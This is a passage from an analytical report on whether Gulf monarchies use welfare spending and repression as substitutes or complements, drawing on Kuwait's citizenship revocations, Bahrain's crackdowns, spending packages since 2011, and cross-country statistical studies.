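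The campaign can also weaken the opposition without targeting critics. Bedouins make up most naturalised Kuwaitis and became the main part of the parliamentary opposition. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that under the revised law, naturalised citizens and their descendants cannot vote or stand for election. If parliament returns, much of the opposition's old electorate will be unable to vote. Most of the 71,059 had not criticised anybody, so their number does not measure how often the state punishes dissent.

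### What former citizens lose and keep

In August 2026, Kuwait's delegation told the UN's committee on racial discrimination that former citizens and their families could keep working in the public and private sectors and receive pensions and schooling (summarised in UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination*, 2026). If that were true of everyone who lost citizenship, the argument about generosity would fail in Kuwait, because they would keep the benefits.

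In September 2025 Kuwait's cabinet granted "Kuwaiti treatment", meaning benefits on a par with citizens', to foreign wives and to people naturalised for their services. Arab Times' *Women and Noble Deed Holders Regain Kuwaiti Privileges* (2025) reported that the electricity ministry was preparing new contracts for about 160 women. Women in government jobs also kept their promotions and allowances.

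Others describe a much harsher experience. In *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, written for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, Stockwood (2026) reports that people hand in their identity documents and then cannot use banks, schools, hospitals or pensions without a valid replacement. They have a year to recover or acquire another nationality, which is practically impossible for someone whose grandparents were the last to hold one. New Lines Magazine met a mother who had lived on the state allowance for widows and housewives. After losing her citizenship, she did not know how she would pay the rent. In DAWN's *A crisis of statelessness*, another woman says the authorities deported her to Egypt in shackles, froze her bank accounts and withheld her wages.

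These accounts can all be accurate, because the benefits are now at the government's discretion. A clause added to the nationality law in 2024 lets the cabinet "retain some of these rights or benefits" if it thinks this is in the public interest, as quoted in Arab Times' *Kuwait grants retirement to women affected by citizenship revocation*. Al-Yousef said on television that the women would get their privileges back only "if their security file is clean". A former citizen who is still treated as a Kuwaiti therefore has less legal protection than before, and the state can withdraw her benefits more easily.

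### Critics and their families

Kuwait took citizenship from Al-Kathiri and his children in July 2025 without giving a reason. He continued to publish videos, including some about wartime arrests. In February 2026 the police held his father for several days, and in late April the authorities seized the family's property. The government then revoked by decree the citizenship of his father and of the relatives who held it through him. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026) cites a source close to the family who says that al-Yousef had threatened the father with revocation five times unless he silenced his son.

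That account of the threats comes from one anonymous source. The decree gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether there was a fault in the family's papers. Al-Kathiri says none of them forged anything, held a second nationality or became Kuwaiti by naturalisation. The order of events supports him, since the state first punished the critic, then arrested his father, and took the father's citizenship after neither step worked.

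On 28 July 2026 another decree removed the citizenship of five activists in exile and a cleric convicted in his absence. One of the five, the blogger Mansoor Al-Muhareb, had taken a list of popular demands to the Kuwaiti embassy in London at one o'clock that afternoon. The decision came at eight in the evening, but his visit probably did not cause it, because a decree covering six people takes some preparation. *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2026) recounts local newspaper reports that the activists' online opinions had undermined "the prestige of the state". The link between speech and punishment is much clearer here than in the mass decrees.

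In other cases the state has a legal ground unrelated to speech. Kuwait's delegation told the UN committee that the state had withdrawn a journalist's nationality because he had voluntarily become an American citizen. The dates it gave match the case of Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, whom Kuwait had detained over reposted war images. Kuwaiti law forbids a second nationality, but that does not explain why the state enforced the rule against him at that time. A review of every citizen's file lets officials find such grounds, and critics have more reason than others to fear that someone will look for them.

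The Kuwaiti government threatened to take Musallam Al-Barrak's nationality if he did not return within a month, according to *Kuwaiti authorities are stripping activists and dissidents of their nationality* (Stockwood, 2026). Al-Barrak, a former member of parliament, had fled to Turkey before a trial for speaking out against state policies. His family is Kuwaiti by origin, but the old distinction between original and naturalised citizens would not protect him.

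### Bahrain

On 27 April 2026 Bahrain revoked the citizenship of 69 people, including those its interior ministry accused of sympathising with Iran's attacks or spying for foreign parties, and their relatives. All were Shia of Iranian descent, and many came from families that had lived in Bahrain for generations. Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026), produced with the Bahrain Institute for Rights and Democracy, found that 33 were children, the youngest 19 days old, and that at least 46 people became stateless.

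The institute found that the state had prosecuted only five of the 69. Courts gave two of them life sentences on espionage charges and another five years for peaceful posts. Officials decided the other cases without a conviction. Bahrain tried and failed to deport some of the group to Iran. It sent others to Turkey, which returned them. Bahrain then held people in a hotel before sending some to Oman.

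Amnesty documented the case of Ali, who reposted a video of an Iranian strike on an American base in Bahrain on 28 February. He deleted it about three hours later. In March the cybercrime police questioned him, checked his phone and accepted there had been a misunderstanding. He signed a pledge of loyalty and promised to publish nothing that could harm the country. On 27 April he learned that he and a relative had lost their nationality anyway. Officials told him these were "sovereign decisions". In May Bahrain sent them abroad on one-year passports marked with an R.

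Ali had done everything the police asked. Citizens who hear of his case may decide never to post about the war, but those who have already posted have less reason to apologise or cooperate.

He also could not appeal to a court. Bahrain ended judicial review of nationality decisions with a decree-law in 2024, and parliament approved it the day after the 69 lost their citizenship. The justice minister said the decree concerned an earlier case and was unrelated to current events, according to Gulf Daily News' *Go ahead for amendments to nationality law*. The appointed upper house then approved it unanimously. Since 2019 the cabinet has also been able to revoke citizenship without a royal decree and without publishing the names.

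Bahrain had used the punishment for years before the war. It took citizenship from 31 people in November 2012, including two former members of parliament, and in 2016 from Isa Qassim, the country's leading Shia cleric. Courts later imposed it in mass terrorism trials, including on 115 people in a single case in May 2018. The annual figures in CIHRS's *Bahrain*, a joint statement by human rights groups, add up to 985 revocations between 2012 and 2019. The state has since restored the nationality of 551 people, a benefit the king could present as mercy.

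### The UAE and Qatar

In December 2011 the UAE took citizenship from seven men connected with the Islamist association al-Islah, saying they threatened national security. It told them to find another nationality and detained those who refused to sign a promise to do so. One of them, Mohammed al-Siddiq, received a ten-year sentence in the mass trial of 2013. In 2016 the authorities took citizenship from three of his adult children while he was in prison.

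The UAE has also used nationality to punish people who were never citizens. In 2011 it arrested Ahmed Abdulkhaleq, a member of the country's stateless minority, along with Ahmed Mansoor and three other men. The next year the authorities obtained a passport for Abdulkhaleq from the Comoros, a poor island state in the Indian Ocean, and deported him to Thailand. He had received little Emirati welfare, so his punishment was almost entirely exile.

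Qatar punished the whole Ghufran clan after some of its members joined a failed coup. From 1996 it took citizenship from families in the clan, and many lost state jobs and housing. It later restored citizenship to most of them, but some were still stateless more than twenty years later.

Bahrain has the longest list of known political cases, even though it has less generous benefits to take away than Qatar or the UAE. This may be because it faces the strongest organised opposition in the Gulf. Generous benefits can make the punishment more severe without determining how many people a ruler punishes.

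### Dismissals, travel bans and relatives

A government can take away someone's job without revoking their citizenship. During and after Bahrain's uprising in 2011, the authorities and large companies dismissed more than 4,000 people, nearly half of them public employees, many for missing work during protests and strikes. Most got their jobs back after the commission of inquiry criticised the dismissals and foreign trade unions complained. Dismissal is easier to reverse than exile, and a government can use it against far more people, including those who did no more than attend a march.

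Kuwait's 2026 law allows the state to withdraw nationality from people dismissed from government posts over their integrity. A civil servant who loses a job this way could then also lose the right to look for another one in the country.

In 2016 and 2017 Bahrain stopped dozens of activists from travelling, often just before meetings of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. Like the Saudi bans, these travel bans kept critics within reach of the state and dependent on it. A government gives up most of that hold when it takes away someone's citizenship and deports them.

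The state can still put pressure on exiles through their families. Mohammed Al-Matar, another of the five exiles in the July decree, wrote that Kuwait had already taken citizenship from his brothers, sisters and children, and that relatives had lost jobs and property. Collective punishment fits a welfare system organised around families, in which children get their nationality from their father and a household gets one house. It also raises the expected cost of criticism. In the example of the woman with benefits worth $2,000 a month, that cost would rise from $80 to $400 if four relatives with equal benefits shared the risk.

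### Justifications and objections

Al-Yousef has called the Kuwaiti measures a painful but necessary correction of irregularities. In March 2025, the emir prayed for a country "clean and free of the impurities that have clung to it". The Daily Tribune's *Move to Bar Legal Challenges to Nationality Rulings* quotes Bahrain's justice minister, Nawaf al-Maawda, telling parliament that nationality matters "are not punishments in the legal sense". He argued that a penalty follows from breaking a law, whereas a state grants or withdraws nationality for its own higher reasons. He added that many countries, including European ones, give their governments wide discretion.

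That comparison omits the fact that people who lose British citizenship on security grounds can appeal to a tribunal. Al-Maawda's distinction also weakens his argument. If the loss of citizenship is not a penalty, the state need not prove that the person did anything, and Bahrain did not try to prove any wrongdoing in the case of a 19-day-old baby.

Human rights groups accept that states may decide who becomes a citizen and may act against fraud. They object to removing citizenship arbitrarily, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids, and to making people stateless or punishing children for what a parent did. Human Rights Watch also cites a 2013 UN report stating that people should keep their nationality until their appeal is over. Kuwait answers that former citizens automatically recover their original nationality. This cannot help someone like Al-Kathiri, who says he never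 had another nationality. Wives who gave up their original nationality to become Kuwaiti depend on a foreign government to take them back.

### Whether the threat silences people

Two residents of Kuwait told Amnesty that the decrees had created a climate of fear and deterred people from speaking. A former member of parliament told New Lines Magazine that Kuwaitis had written slogans on walls even under Iraqi occupation, but that "no one dares even to mention" the campaign today. All three oppose the policy, and they were giving their opinions about other people's motives.

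The magazine's reporters also saw people act on their fear. Most of the women they approached after the mass decree agreed to an interview, then cancelled it or asked them to delete what they had said. The women had lost their citizenship and hoped to recover the benefits, which al-Yousef had made conditional on a clean security file. This is the best evidence that the prospect of benefits keeps people quiet, although it comes from people the state had already punished.

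The evidence is thinner for citizens the state has not punished. One young man whose family had broken no rules said he could wake up one day and no longer be Kuwaiti. He blamed arbitrary decisions, and people who think silence won't protect them have less reason to stay silent. Others gave a different reason for people's silence. The daughter of a woman who had lost her nationality said that people no longer believed in the opposition's leaders. Kuwaitis can also go to prison for an online post, and nobody has separated the effect of that fear from the effect of fearing the loss of a passport and a salary.

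More Kuwaitis are using anonymous accounts to express discontent, which suggests that many who stay silent under their own names are unhappy. Al-Yousef has said that the government is preparing a system to eliminate such accounts. The threat of losing citizenship has the least effect on people who have nothing left for the state to take. A member of Kuwait's long-standing stateless minority told the magazine that he was better off than people who had recently lost their citizenship, because "nothing worse can happen to me".

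## Spending and repression in the Gulf since 2011

In February 2011 Kuwait gave each of its citizens 1,000 dinars, about $3,580. In 2024 it began revoking the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. Oil income rose and fell several times between 2011 and 2024, mostly for reasons unrelated to Gulf dissidents. The threat to the rulers also changed, most sharply in 2011 and 2026. The years in which oil income changed but the threat did not are the most useful for testing how welfare and coercion are related. After a cut in benefits, arrests should rise if the two are substitutes, fall if they are complements, and stay the same if they are independent.

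### Saudi Arabia's two packages

Uprisings drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt in January and February 2011. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia issued spending decrees on 23 February and 18 March. The International Monetary Fund (2011), in its yearly review *Saudi Arabia*, put their combined cost at about 400 billion riyals ($110 billion), or 19% of that year's GDP. The largest items in its breakdown, and the one most relevant to policing, were:

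- Housing: 305 billion riyals ($81 billion), mainly for 500,000 new homes, with the rest for a housing authority and a state fund that lends to home buyers.
- Pay: 46.5 billion riyals ($12.4 billion), for a bonus of two months' salary, a higher transport allowance, and a rise in the government minimum wage from 1,750 to 3,000 riyals a month.
- Interior ministry: 60,000 new posts, at 2.2 billion riyals ($590 million) a year.

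Much of this was promised spending. The IMF expected the government to spend 117 billion riyals of it in 2011, none of it on building the homes. But state employees received their bonus in March, the month for which activists had called a "Day of Rage". Total government spending rose by 23% in 2011 to a record 804 billion riyals, according to Gulf Business' *Saudi Is Spending More Than It Should*.

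Each interior ministry post paid about 3,000 riyals a month, the new minimum wage. The posts served both to employ some of the country's roughly 400,000 jobless citizens and to enlarge the police, and the king was open about the second purpose. In his March speech he called the security forces "the hitting hand" against anyone who threatened the nation's stability and ordered promotions for many of their members, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits*.

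In early March 2011 the Saudi interior ministry and senior clerics restated a ban on all demonstrations. Police had already detained more than 20 protesters in the eastern town of Qatif on 3 March, according to Human Rights Watch (2011). On 11 March hundreds of people marched in the Shia districts of the east, demanding the release of nine men held without charge for over 13 years. Dozens in Riyadh demanded the release of Sunni security suspects. By 27 March the police had arrested more than 100 people in Qatif district and about 45 in al-Ahsa, Human Rights Watch reported. The police released ten after some signed a pledge not to protest again. A deputy governor told families that the others would stay in custody until community leaders "quieted down the streets".

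The king's decrees offered homes and wages to people who wanted them, but made no concession on the marchers' demand to free prisoners. This fits a strategy of satisfying people who are easy to satisfy and jailing the rest. But the threat to the king had also grown, which would have increased both spending and arrests under almost any account of how they are related.

### The UAE, Qatar and Kuwait

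The UAE had no street protests in 2011. On 2 March it announced 5.7 billion dirhams ($1.6 billion) for water and electricity in the northern emirates, which are much poorer than Abu Dhabi and Dubai (Ahram Online, *UAE pledges to improve infrastructure in less-developed regions*, 2011). A week later more than 130 activists asked the president to let all citizens elect the Federal National Council, an advisory body, and give it the power to make laws (Amnesty International, 2011). The government had allowed only 6,600 people to vote in the previous election, in 2006. It announced another election for September. It also raised military pensions, subsidised rice and bread, and got supermarkets to cut some prices by up to 40% (Arab News, *UAE boosts military pensions, seen pre-empting unrest*, 2011).

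The UAE's attorney general accused Ahmed Mansoor and four other activists, arrested in April, of "opposing the government system". On 6 April the Jurist Association, a lawyers' group, had joined three other organisations in petitioning for reform. On 21 April the social affairs minister replaced its elected board with an appointed one, Human Rights Watch (2011) reported. At the end of November, soon after the president freed the five men, the government created a $2.7 billion fund to help poorer citizens with their debts. It also doubled the pay of some state employees, according to TradeArabia's *$2.7 billion UAE fund to help poor citizens* (2011).

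The money for the northern emirates came before the petition, so it was not a response to it. The later benefits did not reduce repression. The number of Emiratis convicted in political cases rose from five in 2011 to 69 in the mass trial of 2013, although there were still no street protests. The rulers probably felt more threatened by then. The Muslim Brotherhood had won elections in Egypt, and Clarke argues that the rulers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh feared its success would strengthen Islamists in their own countries.

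In 2011 Qatar came closest to raising benefits without facing a greater threat of unrest. In September it raised the pay and social benefits of civilian state employees by 60%, of military officers by 120% and of other ranks by 50%, at a cost of $2.7 billion a year. The increase favoured officers, on whom a ruler depends if he has to use force. Arab News' *Qatar raises state salaries, pensions* (2011) reported that David Roberts, an analyst in Doha, saw "no seething mass of anger" behind the decision. In November the authorities arrested the poet Mohammed al-Ajami over poems that criticised Gulf rulers. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2012, and the emir pardoned him in 2016. This is only one case, but it shows that a very rich ruler with a contented population may still punish a critic severely.

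Kuwait gave about 1.1 million citizens 1,000 dinars each and 14 months of free basic food, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait's parliament endorses $4 billion gift* (2011). The grant officially marked national anniversaries, but RFE/RL noted that parliament approved it the day after protests broke out in Egypt. The emir had ordered it the week before, so he may have had Tunisia in mind but can hardly have been reacting to Egypt.

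Opposition protests in Kuwait grew through 2011 and 2012 despite the grant, and the largest drew an estimated 100,000 people, according to The New Republic. In March 2012 the government agreed to raise public-sector wages by 25%, and in October it banned gatherings of more than 20 people. The opposition wanted political reform, and its supporters could accept the money and continue to protest.

### Oman and Bahrain

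Thousands of Omanis began protesting in February 2011 for jobs and the dismissal of officials they thought corrupt. The police tolerated the protests at first. On 27 February, after a crowd burned a police station in the port city of Sohar, police shot one protester dead. That day Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs and unemployment benefit of $390 a month, Deccan Herald reported. In March he dismissed several ministers, and he later gave the elected council some legislative powers, according to Amnesty International (2012). The government promised a further 1 billion rials ($2.6 billion) to "satisfy the demands" of the protesters (Egypt Independent, *Oman to spend US$2.6 billion to satisfy demands of protesters*).

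The state continued to use force after the concessions. Security forces raided the protest camp in Sohar before dawn on 29 March, and a rubber bullet killed a second man on 1 April. In mid-May police and soldiers cleared the remaining sit-ins and held several hundred people in the southern city of Salalah for a day. Human Rights Watch reported that prosecutors charged 15 demonstrators from Sohar and that the court gave sentences of six months to five years. Officials cited by Human Rights Watch (2015) said that in 2013 the sultan pardoned everyone detained or convicted over the protests of 2011 and 2012.

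Bahrain also tried money first, with King Hamad giving each family 1,000 dinars ($2,650) days before protests planned for 14 February. The government had recently offered to free some of the minors it had arrested, according to Al Arabiya's *Bahrain's king gives out cash ahead of protests*. A protester quoted in MEED's *Social unrest hits the Gulf* said, "The BD1,000 is an insult. This is not about money." Security forces then killed several demonstrators, and an official commission of inquiry later found that these deaths brought many more people into the streets and raised their demands.

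In early March 2011, Bahrain's king ordered 20,000 new jobs in the interior ministry. Muneera Fakhro, an opposition leader, welcomed the chance to bring young people from deprived communities into government jobs. Ali Salman, who led the main Shia party, al-Wefaq, told a crowd, "Our problem is a political one," and called for an elected government, Arab News reported.

The other Gulf monarchies pledged $10 billion over ten years to Bahrain and the same to Oman, according to MEED. Bahrain's share would equal about 16% of its current spending (on salaries, subsidies and other running costs) each year. On 14 March 2011, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police entered Bahrain. The king declared a state of emergency the next day, and his forces cleared the protest camp.

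The commission's findings, which Jadaliyya (2011) excerpted, give the best measure of repression for any Gulf state in 2011:

- Thirty-five people died between 14 February and 15 April. The commission attributed 19 civilian deaths to the security forces. Five of the dead belonged to those forces.
- The authorities arrested 2,929 people under the emergency decree and released 2,178 of them without charge.
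- The commission received 559 complaints of mistreatment in custody, all but nine from Shia Muslims, and concluded that many detainees had suffered torture.
- Universities disciplined 534 students. The state also revoked 97 scholarships, though it restored them in May and repaid the missing stipends.

The arrests amounted to about one for every 200 citizens, compared with fewer than one for every 100,000 in Saudi Arabia by late March. The government said Iran was behind the unrest, but the commission found no evidence that established a link.

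The table compares the six states, using The New Republic's figures for the growth of current spending from 2010 to 2011.

| State | Growth in current spending | Unrest | Repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 29% | Protests in many cities | Two protesters killed, several hundred brief detentions |
| Bahrain | 21% | Mass uprising | 2,929 arrests under emergency law |
| Kuwait | 16% | Large protests, mostly in late 2011 and 2012 | Ban on gatherings of more than 20 people in 2012 |
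| Qatar | 15% | No large protests | A poet arrested, later jailed for life |
| Saudi Arabia | 14% | Small protests, mainly in the Shia east | More than 145 arrests by 27 March |
| UAE | 11% | No large protests | Five activists arrested |

Oman and Bahrain, the two states with the most unrest in early 2011, increased spending fastest, although they had the least oil money. This supports Eibl and Hertog's argument that threats make oil rulers generous. The two cases also show why a large increase in spending can accompany either mild or severe repression. Most Omani protesters asked for things the sultan could grant while keeping his throne, but many Bahrainis wanted the power to choose their government, which payments to families could not provide.

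Oman repeated the pattern ten years later. When unemployed people protested in Sohar in May 2021, Sultan Haitham responded within days by announcing 32,000 jobs. By 2 June, the authorities had released most of those they had arrested. The Middle East Democracy Center (2021) noted that Omani authorities tend to treat people who protest about unemployment more gently than the country's strict laws would suggest.

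### The cuts after 2014

The 2011 promises were expensive to keep. The IMF estimated that Saudi Arabia needed oil at $80 a barrel to balance its budget in 2011 and would need $98 by 2016. Saudi Arabia ran a deficit of close to $100 billion in 2015, and in January 2016 oil cost less than $30 a barrel.

The fall in oil prices is a much better test than 2011, because Gulf dissidents did not cause it. All six governments raised fuel prices, and three raised the price of electricity and water in citizens' homes, according to a brief by Jim Krane and Elsie Hung summarised in *End of the 'big oil giveaway' is underway in the Persian Gulf* (2016). In January 2016 petrol cost 56% more in Bahrain than before the latest increases, 50% more in Saudi Arabia and about 35% more in Oman and Qatar. These increases affected drivers more than government budgets. AGSIW (2016), a research institute in Washington,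 estimated that they would save no government much more than 1% of GDP.

In September 2016 Saudi Arabia also cut the allowances of state employees, who made up two-thirds of working Saudis. VOA (2017) called these their first pay cuts. The Express Tribune reported that the king restored the allowances on 22 April 2017, after activists had called for protests in four cities, and gave soldiers fighting in Yemen two extra months' salary. Officials said the budget had improved. The government had already been nervous about price rises. It had dismissed the water minister after complaints about higher bills, and planned a $6.7 billion fund for cash payments to households before raising energy prices further, according to the Oxford Energy Forum. That fund became the Citizen Account.

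Saudi repression did not clearly increase during the cuts. The Committee to Protect Journalists counts journalists in prison on 1 December each year, and its Saudi figure hardly changed between 2015 and 2017, when it was seven. The numbers are small, but the committee collects them the same way every year. On this measure, arrests did not make up for lost benefits. In Kuwait, a dispute over petrol prices led the emir to dissolve parliament in October 2016 and call an election, in which the opposition won nearly half the seats. Kuwaitis still had a legal way to punish ministers for a cut, so the emir did not need to answer their anger with arrests.

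In Bahrain, by contrast, repression increased as the oil price fell. The government revoked the citizenship of 21 people in 2014 and 208 in 2015, according to human rights groups. It dissolved al-Wefaq in 2016, and in January 2017 it carried out its first executions in more than six years. A government that can no longer afford to satisfy people might well punish more of them. But Bahrain had widened its powers to revoke citizenship in July 2014, and some of those who lost it in 2015 had allegedly joined Islamic State. The law and the rise of Islamic State could have produced the increase in revocations even if oil had stayed at $110 a barrel.

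### The Saudi arrests from 2017

In September 2017 Saudi police arrested dozens of clerics, writers and academics. In November the government confined princes, ministers and businessmen in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel on allegations of corruption, and in May 2018 it began arresting women's rights activists. The number of imprisoned journalists rose from seven in 2017 to 26 in 2019. Freedom House lowered the country's overall score from 10 to 7 out of 100 for events in 2017.

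These arrests began five months after the king had restored the allowances and three months after Mohammed bin Salman had become crown prince, which is odd timing if the government was replacing benefits with coercion. Many of those arrested had their own following, money or claim to power, so the succession explains the choice of targets better than the budget does. The timing and the choice of targets strongly support the idea that some Saudi repression is independent of welfare.

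In January 2018 the Saudi government introduced value-added tax, raised petrol prices by more than 80%, and then gave state employees 1,000 riyals a month for a year. Mohammed al-Jadaan, the finance minister, said settlements with the men held in the hotel would pay for the allowances, which were to cost 50 billion riyals ($13 billion). Officials valued the settlements at more than 400 billion riyals, roughly the size of the two packages of 2011, although much of this was in property and shares. If al-Jadaan was right, coercing a few hundred rich people made welfare for millions cheaper to provide. In that respect coercion and welfare were complements, though the state could have found 50 billion riyals elsewhere.

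The next fall in oil prices, in 2020, gives clearer evidence than the first. Saudi Arabia cancelled the 1,000-riyal allowance in June and tripled value-added tax in July. The number of imprisoned journalists fell from 26 to 24. Amnesty counted 27 executions, down from 184 in 2019, partly because the state had stopped executing people for drug offences. The most prominent political arrests of the year, those of the king's brother and a former crown prince, took place in March, two months before the government announced the cuts. None of this suggests that the crown prince needed more repression because he was paying people less, but the pandemic also kept people off the streets.

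### The windfall of 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed the average price of oil from about $70 a barrel in 2021 to about $100 in 2022. Saudi Arabia had a budget surplus of 104 billion riyals ($28 billion), its first in nearly a decade. In July the king ordered 20 billion riyals of extra support for citizens facing higher prices, and the UAE doubled its programme for low-income families to 28 billion dirhams ($7.6 billion).

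Saudi courts did not become more lenient as oil income rose in 2022. The state executed 81 men on a single day in March, about half of them Shia, and 196 people over the year, up from 65 in 2021. In August, appeal judges lengthened Salma al-Shehab's sentence for her tweets to 34 years. The number of journalists in prison fell from 14 to 11, so judging by that count alone, repression would seem to have eased slightly. Also in 2022, the UAE began holding members of al-Islah past the end of their ten-year sentences.

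The longer sentences are not proof that oil money paid for repression, since a government doesn't need a windfall to keep one woman in prison for decades. But the Saudi and Emirati governments were rich enough that they could easily have released these people, and they kept them in prison anyway. This is evidence against the hope that richer rulers will choose to be gentler.

### Budgets and arrests in the war year

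A war in the Gulf can raise oil prices while blocking exports by sea, so its effect on a government's income depends on where the country's terminals and pipelines are. The Emirati federal budget for 2026 was 92.4 billion dirhams ($25 billion), according to the UAE Ministry of Finance (2026), up from 71.5 billion in 2025. The cabinet approved this budget before the war, so the increase reflects earlier plans and not the effects of the fighting. The figure also excludes the separate budgets of the individual emirates.

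Saudi Arabia continued its monthly Citizen Account payments during the war. It paired its coming rise in electricity prices with a cash allowance, as it had done with price rises in 2018. Kuwait, by contrast, reduced the number of people with a legal right to benefits by revoking citizenship.

The wartime arrests began within days, long before any change in oil income could have affected households. The states rank differently when arrests are adjusted for population. Rights groups' count for Bahrain amounts to about 19 arrests per 100,000 residents by early May, while official figures amount to about 10 in Qatar and 3 in the UAE, over shorter periods. Bahrain, the poorest of the three, arrested the largest share of its residents, as the substitutes reading predicts. But Bahrain also had the most citizens who might sympathise with Iran, so the difference may partly reflect a greater perceived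 threat.

### The record against the predictions

The table compares each episode with what we would expect if spending and repression were substitutes, complements or independent of each other. For Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2022, the measure of repression is the number of imprisoned journalists.

| Episode | Benefits | Threat to the ruler | Repression | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 2011 | Up | Up | Up | No single reading |
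| Bahrain, 2011 | Up | Up sharply | Up sharply | No single reading |
| Qatar, 2011 | Up | Low | One severe sentence | Weak evidence against substitutes |
| Saudi Arabia, 2015–16 | Down | No clear change | No clear change | Independence |
| Bahrain, 2015–16 | Down | Uncertain | Up | Substitutes, with other possible causes |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017–19 | Mixed | New crown prince | Up, from 7 to 26 | Independence, with some sign of complements |
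| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Down | No clear change | Slightly down, from 26 to 24 | Independence |
| Saudi Arabia, 2022 | Up | No clear change | Slightly down, from 14 to 11, but harsher sentences | Independence |
| Gulf states, 2026 | Saudi cash payments continued | Up sharply | Up in at least four states | No single reading |

Simple substitution, the idea that rulers repress more when they spend less, fits Saudi Arabia poorly, since two rounds of cuts there brought no visible increase in arrests and a windfall brought no leniency. It fits Bahrain somewhat better. The idea that rulers buy off most citizens and punish the few who want power fits more of the cases than any other, including the contrast between Oman and Bahrain. It is also harder to refute because, like the idea that spending and repression are independent, it allows the number of prisoners to stay the same through cuts and windfalls.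 The Saudi figures from 2015 to 2022 are therefore consistent with both ideas.

These results rest on few separate events. Six countries over fifteen years give ninety observations, but these are not independent, because the same oil price affects all six budgets and the rulers help one another. When Saudi Arabia sends soldiers to Bahrain, for example, Bahrain's record partly reflects Saudi decisions.

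The counts also depend on what a government lets people find out. Bahrain has detailed figures for 2011 because its king appointed a commission and let it publish them. Saudi Arabia has never allowed anything similar, and relatives may keep an arrest secret in the hope of an early release. If people become more afraid to speak to outsiders, recorded arrests can fall while actual arrests rise. Frightened journalists also write less, so fewer are imprisoned, and the drop from 26 to 11 may be a sign that the earlier arrests deterred reporting.

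Changes of ruler are the hardest problem for the Saudi comparison. King Salman took the throne in January 2015, while oil prices were falling, and spent the next two and a half years moving his son towards the succession. A less ambitious heir might have responded to the same budget with fewer arrests, but we can't test this with a single country's history.

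## Statistical and survey evidence on oil money and repression

Cross-country comparisons can partly make up for the limits of a single country's history, because they cover hundreds of rulers and several rises and falls in the oil price. But most of them relate repression to oil income rather than welfare, so finding more repression in oil states would not show that welfare and repression are complements.

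### Oil income and the abuse of rights

In the best-known study, Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Ross then tested whether low taxes and high government spending (the rentier effect) and large military budgets (the repression effect) helped explain this link. He checked whether oil states had these features and whether the link weakened once he took them into account. He found "at least limited support" for both effects.

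Military spending excludes much of the spending on police, and the outcome Ross studied was the type of government, not how it treated its opponents. Two absolute monarchies could get the same democracy score even if one held ten political prisoners and the other held a thousand. His results therefore don't support one interpretation of how welfare and coercion are related over another.

DeMeritt and Young measured abuse itself in *A political economy of human rights*, using data on 141 countries from 1977 to 1999. Their main index covers torture, killings by officials, disappearances and political imprisonment, and in their version it runs from 0 to 8, with 8 the worst. They counted a country as an oil exporter if fuel made up more than a third of its export income.

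DeMeritt and Young found that oil exporters were more abusive than other countries with similar incomes, populations, political systems and levels of unrest. Exporting oil raised the chance of a middling score of 4 by 6.2 percentage points and lowered the chance of a fairly good score of 2 by 5.8 points. This counts against the idea that governments simply substitute benefits for repression, because oil exporters could presumably afford more benefits than the other countries. But the study did not measure benefits, so it could not show whether the generous oil states were the abusive ones.

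The result is also weaker for the Gulf than for oil states in general. When DeMeritt and Young accounted for higher repression across the Middle East and North Africa, the effect of oil income per person was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. All four abuses were more likely in oil exporters, but higher oil income per person was associated with more killing and torture and not with more political imprisonment, the usual punishment for critics in the Gulf.

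Comparing countries with the same income can also leave out part of oil's effect. Richer countries in the study were less abusive, and Kuwait would not have been rich without oil, so oil may have reduced abuse there by raising incomes. Oil could therefore make Kuwait harsher than Switzerland without making it harsher than a poor Kuwait would have been.

Oil can also increase repression before a government has received any money from it. *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression* uses data on newly proved reserves and finds that states increase repression in the years between discovering oil and gaining access to it. Its explanation is that rebels hope to act before the government grows stronger, so the government moves against them first. A bigger police budget cannot explain repression in those years. The finding supports the view of Bove and his co-authors that oil raises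 the threat to rulers.

### A study that measured both spending and repression

A study of 88 dictatorships between 1981 and 2006 comes closest to testing the relationship directly, because it includes government spending as well as repression. It combines records of eight kinds of unrest, from strikes to civil war, into one score for civil protest and another for mass violence. It measures repression with the same index of four abuses that DeMeritt and Young used, and spending by government consumption, the day-to-day cost of public salaries and services.

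The author compared each country with itself over time, and estimated one equation for spending and another for repression. Each equation included the other tool, since a ruler decides on both together. These were the effects of a one-point rise in each kind of threat, a year later:

| Threat | Repression, on the 8-point scale | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence | Up 0.23 points | Up about 2% |
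| Civil protest | Up 0.17 points | No reliable change |

The author argues that strikes and demonstrations are often loosely organised, so a ruler expects force to disperse them and deter others. An armed movement has already organised its supporters, and attacking it may only bring it more recruits. The ruler therefore fights the rebels and also spends money on the people who might join them, as Sultan Qaboos did in Oman during the Dhofar rebellion.

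A greater threat can raise both spending and repression in any case, so the effect of each on the other is more informative. When spending rose, repression did not detectably change. Within the usual margin of error, a doubling of spending would have moved the repression score by less than 0.3 points that year. This is good evidence that spending more does not generally lead dictators to repress much less. The result is consistent with rulers setting spending and repression independently, but also with rulers paying most people and continuing to jail the few whom money does not satisfy.

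In the other direction, each additional point of repression was associated with about 3% less spending. The author concluded that repression can replace spending but spending cannot replace repression. The first claim is doubtful because the 3% effect almost disappeared under a second statistical method.

Dictators with more oil income per person spent more but repressed about as much as other dictators. The extra spending was clearest when threats were low and, for violent threats, also when they were moderate. At high levels of threat, oil-rich dictators were no longer distinguishable from the rest.

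The additional tests show some signs of substitution. Among countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, dictators with more oil increased repression less in response to unrest. Measuring oil by reserves instead of income gave a similar result for mass violence. But the first test excludes four of the six Gulf states, which belonged to OPEC at the time.

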